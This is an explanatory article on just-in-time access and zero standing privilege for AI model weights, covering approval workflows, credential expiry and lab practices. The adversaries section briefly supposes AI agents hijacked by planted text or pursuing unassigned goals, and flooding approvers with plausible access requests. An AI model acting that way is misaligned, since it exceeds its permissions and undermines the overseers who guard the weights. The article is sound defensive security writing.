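# Just-in-time access and zero standing privilege for AI model weights, training pipelines and production configuration

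## What is protected and what standing access means

Just-in-time access controls who can reach the sensitive parts of a computer system. A person or program asks for permission to do a stated task, receives it for a limited time and loses it automatically when the time is up. The goal is zero standing privilege, which means that nobody holds sensitive access outside those periods. Both ideas come from corporate computing, where companies use them mainly to guard administrator accounts. Developers of advanced AI have a particular reason to care about them, because their most valuable product is a file that thieves can copy and that many people and programs have to use in normal work.

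### The assets

Most of the worry is about *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without going through its developer. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights, usually together with the state of the training run. The training software writes checkpoints at intervals so that a run can resume after a crash instead of starting over. The *training pipeline* is everything that produces a model: code, data, storage, machines and the scheduler that assigns work to the machines. *Production configuration* is the settings that control a live model, such as the system prompt (instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), the safety filters and the choice of model version.

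Model weights need guarding because they cost far less to use than to make. In its security framework for preventing weight theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

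RAND confined its framework to theft and copying, but access controls also protect against other violations. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, covers this wider range better. It divides security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. These categories apply to an AI developer roughly as follows.

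| Asset | Someone reads or copies it | Someone alters it | Someone deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | The model runs elsewhere, without filters or monitoring | A model that nobody tested goes into service under the name of one that passed | The developer loses the model, or all training since the last surviving checkpoint |
| Training pipeline | Rivals learn the methods and see the data | Tampered data or code shapes every model trained afterwards | Runs stop and expensive machines stand idle |
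| Production configuration | Attackers learn which filters they have to get around | A filter goes off, or the model changes, for every user at once | The service fails, or falls back on settings nobody checked |

The harms differ in whether they can be undone. Nobody can recall a copied file, so a single period of read access to weights can do permanent damage. Operators can restore an altered setting once somebody notices the change, and they can restore a deleted checkpoint from a backup unless the same permission also covered the backup. The main concern is therefore read access for weights and write access for production configuration.

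The pipeline is harder to protect because much of its value is know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion to the weights report, notes that this knowledge sits in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that some of it can pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. File permissions do little to prevent that. They can do more to protect weights, which run to terabytes for the largest models, although weights rarely stay in one place and each copy has its own list of who may open it. RAND's framework covers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation.

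### One researcher's permissions

Ines, an imaginary researcher at an AI lab, fine-tunes models, which means she trains finished models further on narrower tasks.

Ines's *identity* is the record that the lab's systems use to distinguish her from everyone else, in practice an account in her name. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "principal" for the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. *Authentication* checks that the person at the keyboard is Ines, here by requiring her to type a password and touch a hardware key. *Authorisation* is the separate decision about what she may do. Rather than decide this file by file, the lab gives her a *role*, a named bundle of permissions that lets her read the current model's checkpoints, start jobs on the cluster and write to her team's storage. Once she has logged in, her laptop holds a *credential*, in this case a token that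 it presents to the storage system with each request. The storage system checks only the token, so anyone else who presents it gets the same access as Ines.

Ines received her role on the day she joined, and it has no end date. It is a *standing privilege*, a permission that an identity holds all the time, whether or not it is in use. If she reads checkpoints for eight hours a month, she also holds the permission for the other 722 or so hours. Unless someone revokes it, she would keep it even after moving to another team. *Enforcing Zero Standing Access*, a Microsoft white paper (Kumar and Shin, 2018), gives as a typical example an administrator who has left the job but kept the access.

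Now the lab switches to just-in-time access. Ines loses the checkpoint permission and keeps only *eligibility*, the right to ask for it. When she needs a checkpoint, she sends a request to an *access broker*, which applies the lab's policy and gives her a *grant* of read access to one checkpoint, for four hours, for a task she has named. The lab reaches *zero standing privilege* when the same holds for every person and program that can reach anything sensitive, so that no identity holds sensitive access except during an approved grant. Just-in-time access is a way of granting permissions, and a lab can use it widely but still be far from zero standing privilege if some people or programs keep sensitive access between tasks.

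A shared account can leave standing access in place even when each person's use of it is temporary. Suppose the lab keeps an administrator account for its storage, locks the password in a digital vault, and lets Ines check the password out for four hours. Her access expires, but the account's rights are permanent, so anyone who gets into it another way can use all of them at any time. This is Kumar and Shin's first complaint about older access-management products. An approval with no end date also creates standing access, and CrowdStrike, a security vendor, points out that such an approval only defers the problem.

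Training jobs can also give a person standing access indirectly. Ines may have no checkpoint access of her own, but the jobs she submits run under a service account (an identity for programs) that can read every checkpoint at any time. Because she writes the code those jobs run, she can have one copy a checkpoint to her team's folder without sending a request to the broker. An audit of her own permissions would not show this access.

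Eligibility can also be a risk, because it is permanent. If the broker approves Ines's requests automatically, her eligibility is nearly as useful to a thief as her old role was, except that the thief must take one extra step and leaves an entry in a log. Kumar and Shin suggest that customers begin with automatic approval and add manual approval later for certain tasks. That is sensible advice for getting engineers to accept a new system, but a lab that stops at automatic approval has gained mostly a better record of what happened.

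### Where the ideas came from

The earliest basis for limiting standing access is the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 as one of eight design principles. They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to leave fewer programs to audit when someone suspected misuse. Their wording sets no explicit time limit, though a job presumably ends. Later textbooks added that a user who needs extra rights for one action should give them up as soon as the action is complete.

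In the same tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock needing two keys is sturdier than a lock needing one, because different people can hold the keys and no single deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Multi-party approval, which requires someone other than the requester to agree, applies the same principle in software. The tutorial's glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that a user must follow before gaining access, intended to make room for human judgement about whether the access is needed. The term has fallen out of use, but the request form that Ines fills in is an example.

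The idea of temporary elevation comes from operating systems. On Unix-like systems, an ordinary user can run a particular command with administrator rights through a tool such as sudo. The elevation ends when the command does, but the user keeps the right to elevate permanently and can usually use it without anyone's approval.

Cloud operators added the approver and the time limit. According to iTnews' *Microsoft automates cloud access management for engineers*, Microsoft began work in 2010 on Lockbox, a system to give on-call engineers higher privileges for the length of an outage without letting them see customer data. By 2014, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance had made customers uneasy, Microsoft was advertising the system. eWeek's *Microsoft* (2014) quotes Perry Clarke, a vice-president, promising "literally zero standing access for human beings" to data in its cloud.

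The phrase "zero standing privilege" came years after Microsoft had put the idea into practice, and its best-supported origin is the research firm Gartner. In December 2018 Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for Privileged Access Management*, a survey of products that control administrator accounts, still used "no standing privileged access" and called just-in-time access an emerging method. A Gartner report of 6 September 2019, by Felix Gaehtgens, Abhyuday Data and Michael Kelley, uses "zero standing privileges (ZSP)" and describes it as the purest form of just-in-time access. Remediant (2019), a vendor that the report mentions, quoted the passage in a press release that December. *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)*, by the vendor SSH, credits Gartner with coining the term. Some doubt remains because Remediant's founder said in that press release that the company had been built on a "zero standing privilege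 model" from the start.

Vendors have since disagreed about how strictly to define the term. In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, CyberArk argues that no privileged role may exist between sessions, so the system must create new permissions for each task and delete them afterwards. By this definition, giving Ines a ready-made role for four hours does not count, because an attacker could find the role and use it. This is a strong objection when there are several ways to get into the role. When the broker is the only way, deleting the role improves security less than it might seem, since an attacker who controls the broker can create a new role about as easily as assign someone to an existing one. CyberArk also has a commercial interest in the strict definition, which it says very few vendors can meet.

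### The adversaries

Removing standing access helps most against an outsider with a stolen login. RAND lists several ways to get one, including tricking the owner, cracking the password and finding credentials that someone left exposed. If Ines still had her old role, a thief with her login could read checkpoints immediately, at an hour when nobody was watching. Without that role, the login only makes the thief eligible to request access. The thief must either request a grant in her name, with a reason that a colleague may find odd, or hide on her laptop until she obtains one herself. Hiding works, and expiry rules do not prevent it. Removing standing access also does not stop attackers who break the access control system itself, which RAND treats as a separate category of attack.

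An employee acting alone starts from a stronger position because their identity is genuine and their stated reason may be true. An attacker who bribes or extorts an employee, or plants a job candidate, gains the same advantages. Without standing access, Ines can no longer gather checkpoints freely over a year. She has to request a specific one, someone else has to approve the request, and a record is kept. But once she has access, if the storage system lets her download the file, she can do so that afternoon, before her access expires. Preventing this requires other controls, such as an interface that lets her use the weights without copying them, or an *egress limit*, which caps how much data can leave the protected environment or how fast.

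The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some insisted on a few tens at most, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. Just-in-time access looks like a partial compromise, since many people can be eligible while few hold access at any moment. It should not fully satisfy those who want the stricter limit, because an attacker could still gain by bribing anyone who is eligible.

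Approval loses most of its value when employees collude. Needham's two keys protect against one breach of trust, but collusion involves two. If Ines and her approver are working together, the lab can still rely on the grant's narrow scope, its end time and the record, and the conspirators must recruit another person for each further approver the lab requires. These protections fail if one of the conspirators administers the broker or can edit its logs.

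The remaining adversary is a compromised program or AI agent (a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands). An attacker may have hidden malicious code in a software library the program uses, or planted text that leads a model to execute code; RAND lists both. An agent may also pursue a goal nobody gave it. CrowdStrike extends zero standing privilege to service accounts and agents as well as people. For short jobs, this means a hijacked program can reach only what its current task needs, and only until the task ends. A long training run benefits less because it may need its checkpoints for weeks without a break, which leaves hardly any idle time to revoke access. Agents make approval harder because they can file plausible requests faster than a colleague can evaluate them.

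RAND's scale rates systems by the strength of the attackers they can stop. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, an SL2 system stops most opportunistic efforts by professionals, and an SL3 system stops criminal syndicates and insiders. An SL4 system stops most standard operations by the world's leading state-level hacking organisations. One could plausibly claim that an SL5 system stops most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

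## How temporary access is requested, approved and withdrawn

A grant of temporary access goes through much the same stages in every product, from eligibility to withdrawal. Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all offer general-purpose tools for this, and their documentation is detailed enough to follow a grant from beginning to end.

### One grant, step by step

Ines's team has a model that got worse at arithmetic late in fine-tuning. She wants to inspect the weights saved just after the drop, so she needs read access to that one checkpoint for about four hours.

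Ines became eligible to request access the week she joined the team. In Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, an administrator makes people eligible by creating an "entitlement". According to *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, an entitlement sets who may request access, which roles they may request, the maximum length of a grant (from 30 minutes to seven days), whether they must give a reason, and who must approve. At Ines's lab, the entitlement lets ten researchers request read access to their team's checkpoints for up to eight hours, with one approval. If a careless administrator had included every checkpoint in the company, all the later steps would still run correctly, and Ines could request access to the flagship model.

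The request is a short form.

| Field | Ines's entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Ines (the broker fills this in from her login) |
| Resource | Checkpoint at step 48,000 of run FT-31 |
| Action | Read |
| Start | Now |
| Duration | 4 hours |
| Reason | Arithmetic accuracy fell after step 46,000; inspecting layer weights for the cause |
| Ticket | ML-2291 |

Real tools ask for nearly the same things. Microsoft's sample request includes a role, a scope, a reason, a start time, a five-hour duration and a ticket number. Its scope is the whole directory, although the same page recommends requesting only the resources needed. People copy samples, and a careless entry in the scope field exposes more than one in any other field. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* describes how requesters can narrow an entitlement to particular roles and resources, but this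 is a preview feature for customers on the higher security tiers.

The broker now checks that Ines is eligible for this checkpoint and that four hours is under the maximum, then decides whether a person must approve the request. AWS's *Create approval policies for your nodes*, which covers access to individual machines, gives a fixed order for making that decision. The software looks first for a rule that forbids automatic approval, then for one that permits it, and then for the most specific rule on manual approval. If two manual rules apply to one machine, such as one for production systems and one for databases, the request fails until somebody resolves the conflict. Refusing access in such cases is the right choice for weights, but a labelling mistake can then block an engineer for an afternoon, and if this happens often, people start asking for their permanent access back.

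Ines's request needs one approval. Tomas, who leads a neighbouring team, gets the request by email. He can check that the ticket exists, that it concerns this checkpoint and that four hours is reasonable, but he cannot tell whether Ines is being truthful. In Google Cloud's tool, nobody can approve their own request, and an unanswered request expires after 24 hours.

Once Tomas agrees, the broker changes the permissions on the storage system. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes this as adding a role binding with an end time. A role binding is a line in the access policy that gives a named person a named role. Checks made during activation don't cover later use of the role. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* warns that someone who activates a role on an approved device can then use it from a different one. If a thief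 already has Ines's login on another machine, her legitimate activation gives the thief the permission too.

The broker logs who requested access, who approved it, why, and when the grant began and ended. While the grant is active, the storage system logs each read. An auditor needs both logs, because the broker's doesn't show what Ines did with her access. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* introduces TEAM, a tool for access to whole cloud accounts, in which every logged action carries the identifier of the person who took it.

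She finishes early and gives up the grant. The table follows the permission through the morning, using Google Cloud's names for the states.

| Time | What happens | State of the grant | Can Ines read the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | Ines is eligible and has asked for nothing | None | No |
| 10:00 | She submits the request | Approval awaited | No |
| 10:12 | Tomas approves it | Activating | Not yet |
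| 10:13 | The permission reaches the storage system | Active, until 14:13 | Yes, this checkpoint only |
| 12:50 | She gives up the grant | Withdrawing | For a short while |
| 12:52 | The storage system drops the permission | Withdrawn | No, provided no earlier credential still works |

Google Cloud marks a request "Denied" if an approver refuses it. It marks a grant "Revoked" if an administrator cuts it short and "Ended" if its time runs out. "Expired" is easy to misread, because it means that nobody answered the request in time and the requester never had access.

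If Ines needs longer, she has to ask again, and repeated renewals can turn temporary access back into standing access. Three consecutive eight-hour grants cover a full day, and an approver who agreed to the first request has little reason to examine the next one more closely. A lab can limit this by counting consecutive grants for the same checkpoint. After the third, the next request goes to a different approver, or somebody asks why the work needs a person with access at all. A single very long grant causes the same problem. AWS lets administrators set manually approved access to a machine to last up to 336 hours, or two weeks.

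Afterwards, a reviewer compares the logs with the form to check that Ines read only step 48,000 and that the ticket shows a result. Google Cloud deletes finished grants from its tool after 30 days, so a lab that reviews quarterly has to use the separate audit logs. Eligibility needs its own review because it tends to outlast the work that justified it. Microsoft lets administrators make eligibility permanent, and an AWS walk-through of Microsoft's tool shows a default of one year.

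### Three ways to build the permission

Brokers turn permissions on in three ways, and each leaves something different for an attacker to find between grants.

| Design | During Ines's grant | Left standing between grants | How someone could get round the broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant role | The broker attaches Ines to an existing role | The role and her eligibility | An administrator attaches a person directly |
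| Temporary group membership | The broker puts Ines in a group that has the permission | The group, its live permission and her eligibility | A group owner adds a member |
| Permission made for the task | The broker writes a new permission, then deletes it | Her eligibility and the broker's power to write permissions | A thief steals the broker's own credentials |

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management uses dormant roles, which eligible users activate when they need them. Google Cloud's tool and AWS's TEAM work similarly, giving a person a ready-made set of permissions and removing it later. Tenable's audit guide *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation* notes that the approval requirement covers only activation, so an administrator can bypass it by assigning the role directly. Dormant roles also tend to be broad, because few labs would maintain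 a separate role for every checkpoint. A Microsoft preview feature lets someone eligible for a powerful role activate a weaker one instead, but doing so is optional.

Temporary group membership is popular because it works with any system that can read a list of group members. In the AWS walk-through, a group in Microsoft's directory is permanently linked to administrator rights in Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft's tool adds an engineer to the group for an hour. Amazon's cloud needs no information about requests or approvals. However, the group's permission is always active, so the group is safe only while it is empty. Microsoft's *Extend or renew PIM for groups assignments* notes that administrators and group owners can edit groups through other interfaces and override the access tool's changes. Microsoft also describes the reverse arrangement, in which people belong to the group permanently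 and the group's role is inactive. This is much safer, because someone improperly added to the group only becomes eligible for the role.

Entitle, a broker from the security vendor BeyondTrust, can create a new set of permissions for each grant, attach it to the requester and delete it on withdrawal, as BeyondTrust's *AWS Identity Center* describes. Between grants there is no role to activate or group to join. If a deletion fails, however, the permission remains and nobody is looking for it. The broker must also be able to write permissions everywhere. BeyondTrust's *Long description* of the same setup says that Entitle holds credentials for a primary cloud account and from there can take on roles in every connected account. Microsoft's and Google's tools have comparable power but run inside the platform they control, whereas an outside broker needs credentials that somebody has to store.

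Only the made-to-order design, which creates a new permission for each request, would qualify under CyberArk's strict definition of zero standing privilege. For weights, the better argument for this design is precision, since the new permission can be limited to one checkpoint and one action. Google Cloud provides most of the same benefit by attaching a condition with the resource's name to an ordinary role. Temporary group membership looks like the weakest choice for checkpoints, because it depends on every group owner behaving well.

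### What OpenAI and Anthropic have described

Both companies have published accounts of how they approve access to weights. The earlier one, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024), describes AccessManager, a service OpenAI built to manage internal permissions for its research systems. Each resource has a strict or flexible policy that determines who may approve access. Storage that holds model weights requires multi-party approval, and grants to sensitive resources expire after a set period unless the holder renews them.

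OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to the service. When a researcher searches for a resource, the model suggests roles that would give access to it, so that people rely less on broad, generic roles. People often get excess access because they cannot work out which role they need and ask for one that opens everything. A bad suggestion should do limited harm, since the researcher sees it before requesting the role, and any approvers the policy requires see it too. According to the post, OpenAI also allows exceptions where research needs them, with other controls to compensate.

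That was the position in 2024. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, still lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. The list does not mention time limits, though OpenAI describes it as incomplete. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, includes among the duties making routine access automatic and sensitive access time-bound, for AI agents as well as people. The new manager is also to "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access", so some broad standing access presumably remained when the advertisement appeared.

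Anthropic described its two-party control for model weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. This timing prevents a manager from approving a month of access in advance. The permission expires automatically.

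Anthropic claims only that this makes a compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. The claim is this limited because the ASL-3 security standard leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, and a footnote defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request time-limited access to them. Everyone eligible for a grant is therefore outside the threat that the standard is meant to address. If Anthropic makes another fifty people eligible, the excluded group grows by fifty, even if no more people hold access at any one moment. The RAND interviewees who wanted only a few tens of people to have authorised access could fairly cite this as support. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining work.

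Neither company's account gives the number of eligible people, the usual length of a grant or the share of requests that approvers refuse, so an outsider cannot tell whether the approval process is strict or a formality.

### What approval costs and how it fails

Suppose a lab receives 400 requests a week, each needs two approvers, and each approver spends three minutes on it. Approvals then take 400 × 2 × 3 = 2,400 minutes a week, or 40 person-hours, which is a full-time workload spread among people who already have full-time jobs. Researchers may spend even more time waiting. If each request takes 20 minutes to be approved, they wait a total of about 133 hours a week, though they can usually do something else in the meantime.

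Three minutes is enough for an approver to read the form and open the ticket, but approvers may not bother because almost every request is honest. Suppose the lab has 20 approvers, each handling 40 requests a week, and one of the year's 20,800 requests is malicious. Only two approvers will see that request, so an average approver sees a malicious one once in ten years. People who click "approve" two thousand times a year without ever being wrong will stop reading the requests. Microsoft's tool even lets approvers accept requests in bulk.

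The sample records in Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* happen to show the difference between rubber-stamping a request and checking it. In one, the approver's reason is "Access allowed under existing policy", which would fit any request. In another, the approver refuses because "Issue has already been resolved", which the approver could write only after looking up the issue.

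The best remedy for rubber-stamping is to ask for fewer approvals and expect more of each. AWS recommends something like this for machines, with manual approval for databases and automatic approval for less critical systems. A lab could sort its 400 requests by risk:

| Tier | Requests a week | People per request | Minutes per person | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or already public models: automatic | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
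| Ordinary internal checkpoints: one approver | 80 | 1 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Flagship weights: two approvers | 20 | 2 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Later review of 5 per cent of automatic grants | 15 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |

The total falls from 40 hours to about 13, and reviewers give more than three times as much attention to the requests that could lose the company its main asset. The figures are invented, but the saving does not depend much on them as long as most requests are low-risk. Someone has to keep checking what each tier covers, because teams will press to have their own work classed as routine and an attacker will look for something valuable in the automatic tier.

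Exempting certain hours from approval is worse than exempting certain resources. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, the internal rules of a marketing-software company that uses Google's tool, requires sign-off from a peer or manager during business hours but gives full access without approval during on-call hours. That is understandable for a company that has to fix outages at night, but if the same rule covered model weights, a thief who knew the schedule could wait for on-call hours and take them without approval.

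Even a careful second approver adds little protection if the requester can choose who it is. AWS's TEAM blocks self-approval but allows requesters and approvers to come from the same team. Teammates are the best judges of whether a task makes sense, but are also the most likely to do each other favours. In Google Cloud's tool, anyone in the approving group can answer a request, so where one approval is enough, an accomplice only has to answer first. A broker that picks approvers at random makes collusion harder. In a pool of 20 approvers, a single accomplice gets a given request one time in 20 if one approval is required, and two accomplices both get it one time in 190 if two are required. They can keep trying, but a string of abandoned requests for the same checkpoint should stand out in the log. A random approver may know nothing about the work, so a sensible rule for flagship weights is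 to require one approver from the team and one picked at random from outside it.

A bug in the broker may let a requester gain access without an accomplice. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-1969* describes a flaw in TEAM that let a user modify a valid request and fake the approval. AWS has since fixed the flaw.

A vague reason such as "debugging" fits every request, so even an honest and attentive approver has no grounds to refuse it, and a reviewer has nothing to compare with the log later. Requiring a ticket number doesn't solve this on its own, because neither TEAM nor Microsoft's tool checks that the ticket is real. Google Cloud allows software to act as an approver and look the ticket up, while Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* rules out software approvers entirely. Software can reliably confirm that ticket ML-2291 is open, belongs to Ines and names this checkpoint.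 But it cannot easily tell whether the ticket describes real work, and Ines can open tickets herself. The lookup is therefore more useful as a filter before a human approver than as a replacement for one.

For recurring work, pre-approved tasks work better than free-text requests. A lab might define "weekly regression test" as one program reading three listed checkpoints on one machine for two hours. The security team reviews the definition once, and the broker then approves requests that match it. The requester picks the task from a list, and the log can be checked against the definition. These approvals also need an end date, since otherwise they amount to standing access.

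Reviewing a sample of grants catches some of the misuse that approvers miss, but how much depends on how often it happens. If reviewers examine a random 5 per cent of grants and recognise misuse when they see it, someone who misuses 20 grants has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, chance of being caught at least once. Someone who misuses a single grant has a 5 per cent chance, and if that grant was for reading weights, the weights will have been copied before the review starts. Sampling therefore suits the lower tiers. For flagship weights, reviewers should examine every grant, but preventing theft still depends mainly on the approval beforehand.

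Ines can also catch a fraudulent request herself, which takes little extra effort. Google Cloud's tool emails the requester when a grant becomes active, so she would be warned if a thief used her login to get access, unless the thief also controlled her mailbox. Unlike an approver, she knows for certain whether she made the request.

A lab can test its approvers by having the security team file plausible requests with something wrong in them, such as a closed ticket or a checkpoint that does not match the reason, and counting how many are approved. This is more informative than the refusal rate, because a rate near zero could mean either that approvers are not checking requests or that researchers have learned to file good ones. If approvers stop all of 30 planted requests, the lab can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten requests of that kind, though a real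 attacker's request may be better written.

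## Short-lived credentials and what expiry does not stop

When Ines gave up her grant at 12:50, the storage system took two minutes to remove her permission. Removing it ended her access only if the system checked her permission every time she read a file. Many systems instead accept a signed credential that the user already holds, which works until it expires, even if the grant has ended.

### What a credential contains

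*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines a common format for these credentials, a short piece of text with named fields and a signature. Suppose Ines's broker issues one-hour tokens and renews them while her grant lasts. Her last token before she stopped might look like this:

| Field | Ines's token | What the storage system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The lab's access broker | It accepts tokens from this issuer |
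| Holder | Ines | Nothing, but it puts the name in its log |
| Audience | Checkpoint storage | The token names this system as the recipient |
| Scope | Read step 48,000 of run FT-31 | The request asks for nothing more |
| Issue time | 12:13 | The token is no older than the lab allows |
| Expiry | 13:13 | That time has not passed |
| Token number | 80417 | The number is not on a list of withdrawn tokens, if the lab keeps one |
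| Signature | A long number computed from the other fields | The broker's key produced it, and nobody has changed a field since |

The signature lets the storage system do all this without contacting the broker. The broker signs the token with a private key that only it holds. The storage system has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. If Ines changes the expiry from 13:13 to 23:13, the signature no longer matches and the storage system refuses the token.

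NIST's draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) gives official US guidance on such tokens. NIST, the national standards agency, released the report in September 2026, according to its *News & Updates*. The draft calls this arrangement "stateless". In the "stateful" alternative, the issuer keeps a central record of every session, which other systems consult. NIST describes the central record as typically more secure, because an administrator can end a session there, but historically less practical for large, spread-out systems.

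The draft lists eight things that every token must contain, but scope is not one of them. Jones's seven standard fields do not include scope either, so a lab has to define its own field for it. Under Jones's rules, a receiving system ignores any field it does not recognise, unless the application requires otherwise. If the lab adds a field that limits Ines to one checkpoint, an old storage server may ignore the limit and let her read all of them without anyone noticing. Expiry is optional in Jones's format, so the lab must configure its storage to refuse a token that has no end time.

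### How late a withdrawal can take effect

Suppose the broker issues a credential at time *t* with lifetime *L* and withdraws the grant at a later time *w*. A storage system that never contacts the broker accepts the credential until *t* + *L*, so the withdrawal is delayed by *t* + *L* − *w*. The delay is almost the full lifetime if the withdrawal comes just after issue, and averages half the lifetime if withdrawals come at random moments. Jones also allows a few minutes' leeway for clocks that disagree, which can make the delay slightly longer.

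Ines stopped at 12:50, but her token remains valid until 13:13, 23 minutes later. A single four-hour token would have lasted until 14:13, 83 minutes after she stopped, while 15-minute tokens would have cut the delay to 8 minutes. The 23-minute delay matters little if Ines simply finished early. But if the lab had ended the grant because someone stole her token, the thief could have read about 1.4 terabytes in that time at one gigabyte per second.

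A credential can even outlast the grant's planned end. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), sessions under a role last one hour by default, and administrators can raise this to 12 hours. Suppose a lab gives Ines one hour in a group whose members can open 12-hour sessions. If she opens one in the last minute, her group membership ends on time but she keeps the access for nearly 12 more hours, because the role behind her session has not changed. A question on AWS's user forum, *temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, concerns a similar problem with storage. The broker can prevent such overruns by setting each credential to expire no later than the grant.

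### Shortening the delay

A lab can shorten the delay in several ways, or make a stolen credential harder to use, and it can combine these measures.

| Measure | How long a withdrawn credential can still work | Main cost | If a thief copies the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour lifetime | Up to an hour | Work stops if the broker is down for long | It works until it expires |
| Revocation list, fetched every five minutes | Up to five minutes | Storage needs a rule for when it cannot fetch the list | It works until someone notices and the list updates |
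| Live check at each request | Seconds, or minutes where changes spread slowly | Reads fail if the checking service fails | It works until someone notices |
| Credential bound to one device | As long as before | Every device needs a protected key | It fails on the thief's machine |

NIST's draft recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, and suggests single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Very short lifetimes take little computing power to support, since 10,000 holders who renew every five minutes make only about 33 requests a second. Outages are a bigger problem, because nobody can renew a token while the broker is down. With five-minute tokens, all work stops within five minutes, whereas one-hour tokens give engineers some time for repairs. After a few bad outages, a lab will be tempted to make its tokens last longer, which also gives a thief more time to use a stolen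 one.

A revocation list only needs to include unexpired tokens, so it stays short if token lifetimes are short. The lab has to decide what a storage system does when it cannot fetch the latest list. If the system keeps using the old list, an attacker who blocks the download can use a revoked token until it expires. If the system refuses everyone, a fault in the list stops all work. NIST points out that revocation also depends on somebody detecting the theft.

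AWS uses a form of live check. According to *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke a temporary credential once AWS has issued it, but AWS evaluates its permissions at every request. An administrator therefore changes what the credential permits instead. According to *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, this change may take a few minutes to work. It may also not block all access, because a storage folder can have its own access rules. If those rules let Ines in, the administrator must add an explicit refusal there as well.

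AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a procedure that AWS calls revoking, which adds a rule that refuses every session begun before a chosen time. The rule applies to everyone who uses the role, so cutting off a thief also interrupts Ines's colleagues. A thief who can still log in as Ines can also start a new session. AWS also supports rules against one named person's sessions, which would suit a lab where ten researchers share a role.

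Binding a credential to a device makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere. The token names a public key whose private half stays in a chip in Ines's laptop, and the laptop must use that chip to prove it holds the private key when it presents the token. Binding does not speed up withdrawal of access or protect against malicious software running on the laptop. A thief who logs in as Ines from another machine could get a new token bound to that machine, unless the broker issues tokens only to devices the lab has registered.

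Live permission checks are worth the extra load for checkpoints. Systems usually skip them because they handle huge numbers of small requests, but reading a checkpoint moves a great deal of data under a single permission. A one-terabyte checkpoint read in 64-megabyte pieces takes about 15,600 requests and, at one gigabyte per second, about 17 minutes. If the storage system checks with the broker once a minute and reuses the answer in between, it makes about 17 checks during the read, and withdrawing the permission takes effect within a minute.

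### What expiry does not end

Systems refuse a credential after it expires, but work the holder has already started may continue. NIST's draft defines a token's validity period as the time in which a system may accept it to authenticate a user and start a session. Ending the session requires a separate rule. If Ines opened a terminal on a research machine at 10:20 and the machine checked her token only then, the terminal may still be open at 15:00. A download she begins at 13:12 may also run to completion. The lab can prevent this by routing sessions through a gateway that closes them when the grant ends.

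Mounted storage, a disk or folder that a machine has attached as if it were its own, can likewise stay accessible after permission is withdrawn. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk. When a machine attaches the disk, special hardware receives the disk's decryption key and keeps it until someone detaches the disk. If an administrator disables the master key that protects the disk's key, the machine can still read and write. Only the next attempt to attach the disk fails, so a machine that nobody restarts could keep its access for months.

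A *refresh token* is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, so that users do not have to log in every hour and long-running jobs can continue. A thief who takes one can keep getting new access tokens as the old ones expire. The broker handles every exchange and can prevent this, but only if it checks each time that the grant is still active. Even then, access tokens it has already issued work until they expire. NIST's draft warns that one compromised login may have many associated access tokens, and that cancelling them all may be technically impossible in a stateless system.

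The holder may also have used the grant to create an account, a key or a scheduled job that does not expire. Read access to one checkpoint does not allow this, but administrator access usually does. After an administrator's grant ends, reviewers should list what the administrator created and remove anything the task did not need.

Decrypted copies are harder to find. To inspect the weights, Ines's program has to load them into memory in readable form, and it may leave pieces in a cache or temporary folder. To remove these, the lab can give her a machine that it wipes when the grant ends. If she has copied the weights to her own disk, none of these measures affects that copy.

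### Withholding the decryption key

Withdrawing Ines's login removes one way for her to reach a file. If the lab has also encrypted the file, it can withhold the decryption key so that she cannot read any encrypted copy, wherever it is stored.

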